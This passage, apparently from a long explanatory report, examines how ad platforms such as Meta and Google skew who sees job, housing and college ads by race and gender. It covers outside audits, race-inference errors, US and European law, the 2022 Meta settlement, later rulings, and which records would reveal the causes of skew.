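When the variance is too high, the system changes the ad's bids. In the earlier example of a college competing with a shoe shop, the programming course scored 2.4 cents on the woman's screen and lost to shoes at 3.0 cents. If the system multiplied the college's bid by 1.3, the course would score 3.12 cents and win, with no change to the predicted click rate. The part of Meta's system that makes these adjustments does not receive a label for each user's race or gender. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to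 predict whether raising or lowering the bid will help.

The formula counts showings rather than people, so an ad can satisfy it while reaching far more men than women. If 100 men see an ad once each and one woman sees it 100 times, the showings are split equally between men and women.

### Testing the system from outside

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) changed the paired design so that the content stayed the same and the system was the only intended difference. They ran each ad once with no special label and once labeled as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. None was for housing, so leaving off the label broke no rule.

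Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The two versions went to different random groups of 30,000 voters, because identical ads would otherwise have competed for the same people. This made other advertisers' bids slightly less equal between the two versions than in an ordinary pair. Six ads, two attributes (race and gender) and three repetitions gave 36 comparisons.

Without the system, variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 comparisons. With it, variance fell below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. There was less gender variance to correct, since 15 of the 18 unlabeled ads were already below 5 percent.

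These figures make the system look slightly better than the evidence supports. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads that ran with the system on. Those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The experiment shows convincingly that the system pulls very different ads toward a similar racial mix, but it cannot independently show that this mix is the one Meta is supposed to aim for.

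The system had much less effect on ads with other labels. The researchers ran the hair product ad, which they expected to skew toward Black women, under each label on three audiences:

| Label | Share of showings to Black users |
|---|---|
| None | 60–65% |
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |

Meta had extended the system to job and credit ads voluntarily, without the binding targets that applied to housing ads. One hair product ad is a small sample, but the contrast suggests that a job ad could keep much of its original skew.

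Across the 36 comparisons, turning the correction system on also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82 percent on average and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02 percent. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product ad, the gap narrowed partly because fewer people in both groups saw the ad. A similar drop for housing ads would be bad for people looking for an apartment. The experiment measures everything that the housing label changes, so some of the lost reach and higher cost could come from effects of the label other than the correction.

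As an alternative to Meta's system, Imana and colleagues divided the $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person. A balanced audience therefore need not be as expensive as Meta's method made it. Ordinary advertisers usually don't know their audience's race, so they could not divide the budget this way themselves, but Meta already estimates race for its own system and could do it for them.

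### When the viewers' race is a guess

The location method depends on voter records that list race, and only a few US states publish them. Elsewhere, a tester can estimate a person's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial makeup of people who share the person's surname with that of the area where the person lives. Meta uses BISG to measure variance by race.

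BISG often gets people's race wrong. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) applied it to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew. They labeled a person Black or white if the estimated probability of that race was above one half. Of the people labeled Black, 47 percent were white, and of those labeled white, 14 percent were Black.

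Such errors tend to hide skew, because each group labeled Black or white is really a mixture. Suppose a neutral ad reaches 10 percent of everyone, while a job ad reaches 8.7 percent of Black users and 11.3 percent of white users. If the audience has equal numbers of each and the labels are correct, the job ad's viewers are 43.5 percent Black and the neutral ad's are 50 percent, a gap of 6.5 points. With BISG labels and the error rates above, the job ad's viewers appear to be 47.6 percent Black, and the gap shrinks to 2.4 points. With 2,000 viewers per ad, z falls from about 4.1 to 1.5, and the tester would report no significant skew.

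Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, labeling errors always shrink a real skew and never create a false one. They also proposed a correction in which the tester measures the error rates on people whose race is known, then uses them to calculate which levels of delivery to each group would have produced the reported totals. In simulations, the correction revealed skew that the uncorrected test had missed.

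The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, or to things that track it closely. If a platform responds mainly to neighborhood, its choices may match the BISG labels better than they match race, and errors in those labels could then exaggerate a racial skew. The correction also enlarges the whole measured gap, including any part due to chance, but the z-test treats the corrected counts as direct observations. A tester who used the correction to accuse a platform would therefore need a wider margin of error.

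### When the viewers' gender is missing

Google's advertising system labels users male, female or unknown. If an ad reaches 450 women, 350 men and 200 people of unknown gender, women are 56 percent of the viewers labeled male or female, but their true share of all viewers could be anywhere from 45 to 65 percent. In a paired test, the unknown viewers do little harm to the comparison if they are alike for both ads, but the tester usually can't check that. People may be labeled unknown because they are not signed in or leave few traces online, and this may be more likely for non-binary people.

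Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, studied this problem in a US state agency's real campaign for a website that helps small businesses. The agency wanted its Google search ads to reach men and women equally. Over 31 weeks in 2024, one version of the campaign was set to maximize clicks, and 55 percent of its showings to users with a known gender went to men. Another version was set to reach people who would go on to use the website, and men received 48.6 percent of its showings to users with a known gender.

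Advertisers can correct a skew by running separate campaigns for men and women, but this excludes everyone whose gender is unknown. Google does not let advertisers target the unknown group alone, so Corpus and Koenecke alternated between two arrangements in early 2025. In one, a campaign for women ran alongside one for men and unknown users. In the other, a campaign for men ran alongside one for women and unknown users.

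| Campaign's goal | Men's share, original | Men's share, single-gender campaigns | Men's share, campaigns that included unknown users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 55.0% | 52.2% | 54.7% |
| Use of the website | 48.6% | 52.6% | 49.4% |

Corpus and Koenecke present the campaigns that included unknown users as a useful compromise because these cost less per showing than the single-gender ones. But they had little effect on skew. In the clicks campaign, men's share fell by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error, and the new campaigns ran for just six weeks at a different time of year. Spending did become more equal between men and women. To see how much the missing labels might matter, the researchers also simulated several possible mixes of men and women among the unknown users. Under most of these mixes, the new campaigns came closer to an even split than the original had.

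### What paired ads leave unexplained

Paired ads can show that a platform's response to an ad's content changes who sees it, but not why the platform's model favors a group. With the for-profit colleges, the model may have learned from Black users' earlier clicks, from years of advertising that the colleges had aimed at Black users, or from a pattern in the colleges' websites. The advertiser would see the same report in each case. The transparent images showed that the software responded to the picture in one set of Facebook ads, but the researchers could not see how it had learned to connect pictures with gender.

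An advertiser can't tell whether the predictions were accurate, either. The report gives the number of men and women who clicked, but not the click rates the platform predicted for them. Clicks also come only from people who saw the ad, so if the platform showed a lumber job to very few women, those women may differ from the women who didn't see it.

Real campaigns are harder to explain than the researchers' pairs, because targeting, rivals' bids and predictions can all contribute to a skew at once. Corpus and Koenecke knew their agency's settings but still could not isolate the cause of the skew in its campaigns. Men clicked more often in the campaign optimized for clicks, so Google may have favored them for that reason. But women were slightly more likely to go on to use the website, and the campaign optimized for such users did not consistently favor women.

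New ads also cannot reconstruct an old campaign. A researcher could buy a coaching ad on Google today, pair it with another ad, and find that the coaching ad goes mostly to men. That result would make prediction a more plausible cause of the gap in May 2014, but it would not reveal which audience the Barrett Group had selected, what its rivals were bidding to reach women that week, or what Google's model had learned by then.

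## Legal responsibility and remedies when the cause is uncertain

A court or regulator doesn't always need to know who caused a gap in an ad's audience. Some laws depend only on whether an ad favors one group, while others depend on whose decision produced the favoritism. Datta and colleagues (2018) applied US law to the coaching ads of May 2014 under each possible cause. They concluded that nobody appeared to have broken the law, mostly because of the kinds of companies involved.

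### What US law says about job and housing ads

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids job ads that indicate a preference based on sex, race, color, religion or national origin. The Fair Housing Act has a similar ban for housing ads. Both bans cover an ad's placement as well as its wording. In 1973, the Supreme Court ruled against newspapers' separate "help wanted" columns for men and women, even where the text of each ad was neutral. Federal housing regulations also treat it as a sign of preference if an advertiser chooses media or locations that keep part of the market from hearing about a home.

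Intent is irrelevant under both bans because courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the ad. In *Capaci v. Katz & Besthoff*, a 1983 appeals court case, a woman who placed a company's job ads had only been trying to get the best response, based on her experience of which gender would be more interested in the job. The court still found a violation of Title VII. A platform that shows a job ad mainly to men because it predicts more clicks from them has much the same excuse.

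The bans are harder to apply to targeted ads, since readers can't see the targeting. A man who received the coaching ad saw neutral text, and a woman who didn't receive it saw nothing. Datta and colleagues suggest that a user whose settings page lists only a gender might guess that the ads depend on it, though they admit this "may argue too much". Their comparison with newspapers is more persuasive. Women could at least read the men's column, so it would be odd if the law banned the column but allowed a system that withholds the ad altogether.

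Title VII did not cover the coaching ads because its advertising ban applies only to employers, employment agencies, labor unions, and joint committees of unions and management. The Barrett Group sold coaching and did not promise anyone a position at a particular firm. Google is unlikely to count as an employment agency, which the law defines as a body that regularly undertakes to find workers for employers or jobs for workers.

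That conclusion is somewhat uncertain. Datta and colleagues point out that courts and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, came to apply the ban to newspapers, which are not on the list either. Several states, including California, New York and Pennsylvania, also forbid anyone to aid employment discrimination. Google could be liable under those laws if an employer used its system to target job ads by gender, but the Barrett Group was not acting as an employer.

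### Liability under each possible cause

The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory advertising applies to everyone, so Datta and colleagues asked what would happen if the same system had steered a housing ad. The platform would probably rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects an online service from liability as the publisher of content that someone else created. A service loses this protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

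Two appeals court decisions from 2008 show the limits of Section 230's protection. It protected Craigslist when users posted discriminatory housing ads, because nothing in the service induced them to do so. It did not protect Roommates.com, which had required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and had built profiles from the answers.

The table applies the paper's reasoning to a housing ad that reaches mostly men.

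| Cause | The advertiser | The platform |
|---|---|---|
| The advertiser selects men | Could be liable | Section 230 probably protects it |
| The platform's model selects men | At risk, though it had no control | Could be liable |
| The advertiser picks keywords correlated with being male | Could be liable, but less clearly | Depends on how it uses the keywords |
| Rivals outbid the ad for women | At risk, though it had no control | Could be liable |

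When the advertiser selects men, the platform has only supplied an option, which Datta and colleagues regard as a neutral tool. They found their own conclusion troubling because it might also protect Facebook from liability for the "ethnic affinity" exclusions that ProPublica used in 2016.

When the platform's model selects the audience, the advertiser may not know about it. The ad itself is neutral, and only the choice of audience makes it unlawful. Since the platform made that choice, it loses its protection on this analysis. The law still holds the advertiser to a strict standard, even though the platform controls who sees the ad.

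Keywords fall somewhere in between. In cases about sponsored links, courts had held that Google's keyword suggestion tool was neutral because advertisers could accept or reject the suggestions. But if Google uses an advertiser's keywords to decide who sees an ad, it contributes more and may lose its protection. The advertiser, the Barrett Group, said it wanted experienced, well-paid people over 45, and the paper leaves open whether the EEOC would read that as a preference for men. In an employer's ad, the age limit would be a more obvious problem, because a separate law bans preferences based on age.

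The answer is most debatable for the fourth cause, in which rivals outbid the ad for women. Datta and colleagues argue that the platform is just as responsible in this case, because advertisers decide only what to pay and the platform decides who sees what. But they call a platform's system neutral when it follows an advertiser's instruction to exclude women, and hold the platform responsible when it follows a shoe shop's instruction to bid $3 for women and $1 for men. A platform could reply that it carried out its customers' instructions in both cases. If a court agreed, a woman who missed a housing ad because the shoe shop outbid it might have nobody to sue, since the shop was not advertising a home.

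### Later rulings and the federal position

Two rulings from 2023 suggest that Section 230 may not protect a platform even when the advertiser selects the audience. In *Vargas v. Facebook*, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived a suit by people who said that Facebook's tools had let housing advertisers exclude them. It treated Facebook as a co-developer of the content because Facebook had created the tools. In *Liapes v. Facebook*, a California appeals court let a woman sue over insurance ads that she said she wasn't shown because of her age and gender. Her complaint covered both the advertisers' selections and Facebook's delivery algorithm. Both courts decided only that the suits could go ahead, not whether Facebook had discriminated, and the *Vargas* decision is not binding precedent.

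Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform when its own model selects what users see. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that a platform's recommendations are its own expression, so Section 230 does not cover them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the Fourth Circuit held that ranking and recommending posts is part of publishing, so Section 230 covers it. Both cases were about harmful content rather than ads, but a platform accused of steering housing ads would have a stronger Section 230 defense in the Fourth Circuit.

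A plaintiff who cannot prove an unlawful preference may still be able to prove disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without adequate justification. This approach is useful when the cause is uncertain, because the plaintiff doesn't have to show that anybody meant to treat women differently. Title VII allows such claims, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act does too.

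In April 2025, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. The order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue. But an agency has more power than most plaintiffs to investigate a platform, and the order makes agencies less likely to use that power. Federal agencies had already received complaints about ad delivery by then. In December 2022, for example, Real Women in Trucking (2022) asked the EEOC to investigate gender and age discrimination in how Facebook advertises jobs.

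### The 2022 US settlement with Meta

The federal government's case against Meta ended without a ruling on any of these questions. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) opened the case in August 2018 and issued a formal charge in March 2019. The Justice Department sued on June 21, 2022, and filed a settlement the same day. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the government alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to decide who received housing ads. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied all wrongdoing, and the parties settled before anyone had testified.

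Meta's settlement with the government covered both targeting and delivery, so the government never had to establish which had caused a gap in who saw housing ads. For targeting, Meta could not offer housing advertisers any option that described a protected group or appeared to be associated with one, and the government had 30 days to object to any option Meta wanted to add. Meta also had to stop using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, for housing ads. For delivery, it had to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts bids when the makeup of an ad's audience differs too much from that of the people eligible to see it. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size.

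In January 2023, the parties agreed on targets for housing ads with at least 1,000 showings. The gap between the eligible and actual audience had to be no more than 10 percent by sex for 91.7 percent of these ads, and by estimated race for 81 percent. Imana and colleagues found these targets weak because every ad counts once, however many people see it. Suppose Meta runs 100 housing ads, of which 81 have 1,000 showings each and 19 have a million each. If the 81 small ads meet the 10 percent limit on race, Meta meets that target, although more than 99 percent of showings belong to ads that may not. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but the target would not have prevented it.

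An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, checked the results. Meta paid the reviewer and could propose which firm to use, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months, Meta gave Guidehouse a table with a coded label for each housing ad, how many times it was shown to each group, the corresponding figures for the eligible audience, and the resulting gap. Guidehouse recalculated the gaps and counted how many ads met the limits. According to Imana and colleagues, it could do little to check whether the numbers of showings were accurate, and it received no information about costs.

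The reviewer could ask Meta for more information, but only what was needed to verify the targets, and a court could settle any dispute. It would be hard to argue that verification required rivals' bids or predicted click rates. The settlement therefore produced regular figures on the size of the gaps without explaining them. Meta had to report the likely cause, and what it was doing about it, only if the reviewer could not verify that Meta had met a target.

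Guidehouse had issued five reports by the end of 2024. The settlement was to last four years from the court's approval on June 27, 2022. Next TV's *Meta's Targeted Ad System Now Under Court Oversight* reports that the Justice Department described Meta as being under court oversight "through June 2026". The agreement does not require Meta to keep the system running after the settlement ends.

### The Dutch finding on job ads

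The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled against Meta on February 18, 2025, without establishing exactly how the company's algorithm determined who saw job ads. The complaint came from Global Witness, a campaigning organization based in Britain, and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group.

Global Witness took real vacancies from the job site Indeed and paid to advertise them on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording. It had results after about a week. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, described the tests in an October 2026 interview with Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*. *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, gives the most extreme figures. The audience was 97 percent women for receptionist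 jobs and 96 percent men for mechanic jobs.

Global Witness ran such tests in six countries, including France, India and South Africa. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, on average across countries, men made up 90.9 percent of the audience for jobs that people associate with men, such as mechanic, and women made up 78.6 percent for jobs such as preschool teacher.

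Unlike Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's work on delivery drivers, these tests didn't compare jobs with similar qualifications, so the mechanic figure alone doesn't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong. But the general price of reaching women probably doesn't explain the pattern, since women made up almost the whole audience for the receptionist ad.

A summary by the same law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, gives the Institute's reasoning. Showing vacancies to Facebook users counts as a service under Dutch equal-treatment law, so Meta must provide it without discriminating. Global Witness's research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group. Meta then had to disprove the presumption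 and failed to do so.

Dividing the burden of proof this way makes sense when only one side has the records. Global Witness could show who had seen its ads but not why. Meta could have produced its predictions, or evidence that something else had caused the gaps. If the complainants had needed to prove what caused the gaps, Meta could have won by disclosing nothing.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* reports that Meta had also told CNN in 2023 that it did not let advertisers target job ads by gender. The complaint, however, was about how Meta's system delivered the ads, not how advertisers targeted them. Global Witness quotes a spokesperson's response to a similar complaint in Britain, which said that the system tries to show people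 the ads "they will be most interested in".

Meta's most important concession was that its algorithm can use gender as one piece of data. The Institute noted that Meta had not disproved that this could reinforce stereotypes. It also held that Meta has a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it finds, and that Meta had not shown it was doing so. A company can therefore fail this test by not monitoring its algorithm, and it can't excuse a gap by saying that nobody there knew about it. That excuse was at least plausible for Google in May 2014.

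The Institute did not accept every gap as discrimination. The complaint also covered age, and Global Witness had found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others. However, Anadolu Ajansı reports that the Institute found no age discrimination.

According to Dotto, the Institute's decision is not legally binding, so HRD's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm* overstates its force by saying that the Institute "ordered" Meta to change the algorithm. A court would have to consider the decision if the case went further, and a Dutch lawyer told CNN that the data protection regulator could impose fines.

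### Cases in France and Washington, D.C.

The complainants took the same research to France. Anadolu Ajansı reports that at the end of 2025 the French equality watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also decided that Meta's algorithms discriminated unlawfully. It gave Meta three months to fix the problem. Two national bodies had now reached the same conclusion from the outside tests, although neither had the power of a court.

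A US case has gone further in the courts. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), filed in February 2025, alleges that Meta racially discriminates in access to higher education by steering ads for for-profit colleges toward Black users and ads for public colleges toward white users. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had measured this pattern in 2024. On July 24, 2025, the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss any part of the case, according to the Washington Lawyers' Committee's *ERC Wins Motion to Dismiss Lawsuit Challenging Meta for Discrimination in Advertising*. At that stage, a court decides whether the allegations would break the law if they were true, so the plaintiffs still have to prove them.

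The suit relies on local law, so it is not limited by Title VII, which covers only a few types of organizations, or by the federal retreat on disparate impact. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar*, describes the theory that Facebook and Instagram are businesses open to the public, that useful ads are part of what users get for using them, and that Meta provides a different quality of service depending on race. The court held that the allegations could amount to both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Brody used to lead the legal team that developed the case and so is not neutral, but the court itself called the allegations "archetypal" discrimination claims.

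The case also includes consumer protection claims, which depend less on the cause. Meta tells users that it picks the ads most relevant to them as individuals. The court held that this statement could be deceptive if Meta relies on group stereotypes, and that failing to disclose the practice could be deceptive too. The Equal Rights Center would have to prove what the system does and what Meta said about it, but not whether the stereotype came from users' clicks or an engineer's decision.

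Meta will probably argue that its ads match what people want on average. Brody answers with *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 case about segregated railroad dining cars. The Supreme Court held that a railroad could not refuse a passenger by pointing out that it served people like him on average. This is a good reply to the claim that women rarely click on an ad. The comparison is imperfect because the passenger had asked for a seat, while Facebook users don't ask for college ads. But users are worse off in one way, because unlike the passenger, they don't know what they were refused.

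### Which records would identify the cause

The gap in the coaching ads could have come from exclusion, a rival's bid or a low prediction, and each would leave a trace in different records.

| Record | What it would show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign settings and their history | Whether the advertiser excluded women or chose correlated traits | The advertiser and the platform |
| Bids from competing advertisers | Whether rivals paid more to reach women | The platform, and each rival for its own bids |
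| Predicted click rates | Whether the platform expected fewer clicks from women | The platform |
| Auction logs, including ads eliminated early | Which of these decided each showing | The platform |

Settings used to be the easiest of these to interpret, but they are becoming harder. On October 19, 2026, Meta introduced an option that lets an advertiser name a gender and an age range for each picture or video in a campaign. Rijo (2026) explains in *Meta's per-creative audiences force ad sets to stay open to all genders* that the campaign as a whole has to stay open to all genders. Meta has not said how delivery treats the advertiser's choice. An investigator who requested only the campaign's main audience settings would see an ad open to everyone, even if the advertiser had marked its only picture as suited to men.

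With complete logs, a platform could replay old auctions and change one input at a time. In a hypothetical example, a coaching ad competes in 1,000 auctions for men and 1,000 for women, and wins 400 of the men's auctions and 100 of the women's. The platform reruns the women's auctions with the click rates it had predicted for men, and the ad wins 250. It then restores the original predictions and lowers rivals' bids to what they paid for men, and the ad wins 200. With both changes, the ad wins 400.

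Predictions alone therefore account for 150 of the 300 missing wins, and bids alone for 100. The other 50 are recovered only when both change. Although the logs fully explain what happened in these auctions, there is no single correct way to divide those 50 between the platform and the rivals, so a court that wanted to apportion damages would have to choose a method. The replay also assumes that advertisers would have bid the same if the results had been different, which becomes less realistic as the changes get larger.

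### Who can obtain the records

A plaintiff whose case survives a motion to dismiss can usually demand relevant documents from the other side. The Equal Rights Center could therefore obtain Meta's predictions through its suit, although courts often let companies keep such material confidential. Regulators can demand records without suing first. After investigating, HUD made an allegation about what Meta's algorithms used, which goes further than an outside test can. But the settlement ended the case before the government had to prove that allegation in public.

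In Europe, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives outsiders some rights. Article 39 requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of each ad while it runs and for a year afterward. The archive must show who paid for the ad, how many people it reached, and the main criteria the advertiser used to include or exclude particular groups. For an ad like the one for executive coaching, this could reveal whether the advertiser had excluded women, but the archive would not contain bids or predictions.

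Meta's archive has also broken down the audience of ads shown in the EU by age and gender. A researcher can use it to look for real campaigns that were open to everyone but reached mostly men, without creating profiles or buying ads. Such a search could cover thousands of campaigns, while the 2015 study's gender result depended on one. It would still not rule out rivals' bids or the platform's predictions as causes.

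Article 40 lets regulators require a platform to hand over data and explain how its algorithms work. Researchers can apply through a national regulator for data that isn't public if they are independent of commercial interests, can protect the data, and are studying a "systemic risk" to the EU. The act's list of such risks includes harm to the right not to be discriminated against, so a study of job ads could qualify. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets, and it could readily object to sharing predicted click rates on those grounds. The detailed rules for these applications took effect only in October 2025.

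The easier forms of access have already met resistance. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get even public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for shortcomings in its ad archive and for obstructing researchers.

The DSA also requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year. Solarova and colleagues examined the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. The auditors followed an international standard that grew out of financial auditing. They inspected documents and samples of code, interviewed staff and observed procedures. These methods can establish that a company has a policy against showing certain ads to minors, but a written policy is weak evidence of what a constantly changing algorithm does.

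The researchers found that auditors checked the same legal requirement in very different ways, partly because the DSA does not say how much evidence is enough. They recommend adding tests with simulated users. An auditor would be better able than an academic to follow up on such a test. After finding that female profiles missed a job ad, the auditor could ask the platform for the bids and predictions behind those particular showings.

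The rules these audits covered do not prohibit every kind of discrimination. One bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, which includes race, religion, health and sexual orientation but not gender. Google's old policy on interest-based ads also left out gender.

### Audits run with the platform's help

Platforms have a legitimate reason not to hand over their logs, which record what millions of people looked at and clicked on. *Having Your Privacy Cake and Eating It Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2023) proposes giving the auditor a summary of the platform's predictions for a group, without any individual's data.

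The auditor chooses an ad and a list of people whose gender is known. The platform runs its prediction model on each person, as it would in a real auction, but doesn't need to show the ad to anyone. It then adds a small amount of random noise and reports how the predictions are distributed among the men and among the women. The noise follows a standard called differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person from the results.

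In an invented example, the list contains 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the ad is for the programming course, which needed a predicted click rate above 0.75 percent to beat the shoe shop. The platform reports that 6,012 men and 3,987 women are above that level. The true numbers might be 6,000 and 4,000, but the noise is far too small to hide the gap. The auditor has learned that the platform's predictions favor men for this ad, and this result doesn't depend on rivals' bids, the time of day or who was online.

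The noise added to protect privacy means the auditor needs a larger group to get an equally precise answer. For the fairness measure analyzed in the paper, the group typically has to be about four times as large, and never more than 6.34 times. Facebook's audience is large enough to make this a minor inconvenience.

This would provide direct evidence of what paired ads can only suggest, but it would apply only to the model as it is on the day of the audit. And if the predictions are accurate, the auditor would have found the cause of a gap without settling whether the law should allow it.

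The auditor also has to trust that the platform used its real model, but can check this by buying a few ads and seeing whether their audiences fit the reported predictions. Imana and colleagues recommend test ads for a similar purpose under the US settlement, where the reviewer had to rely on Meta's own counts. To protect privacy, Meta added noise to its figures and estimated each eligible audience from a sample of about 6,000 users, so a small mismatch could come from the noise, sampling error or a mistake by Meta. If the reviewer had bought ads aimed at people whose race was already known, a serious error in the reported audiences would have been much easier to detect.
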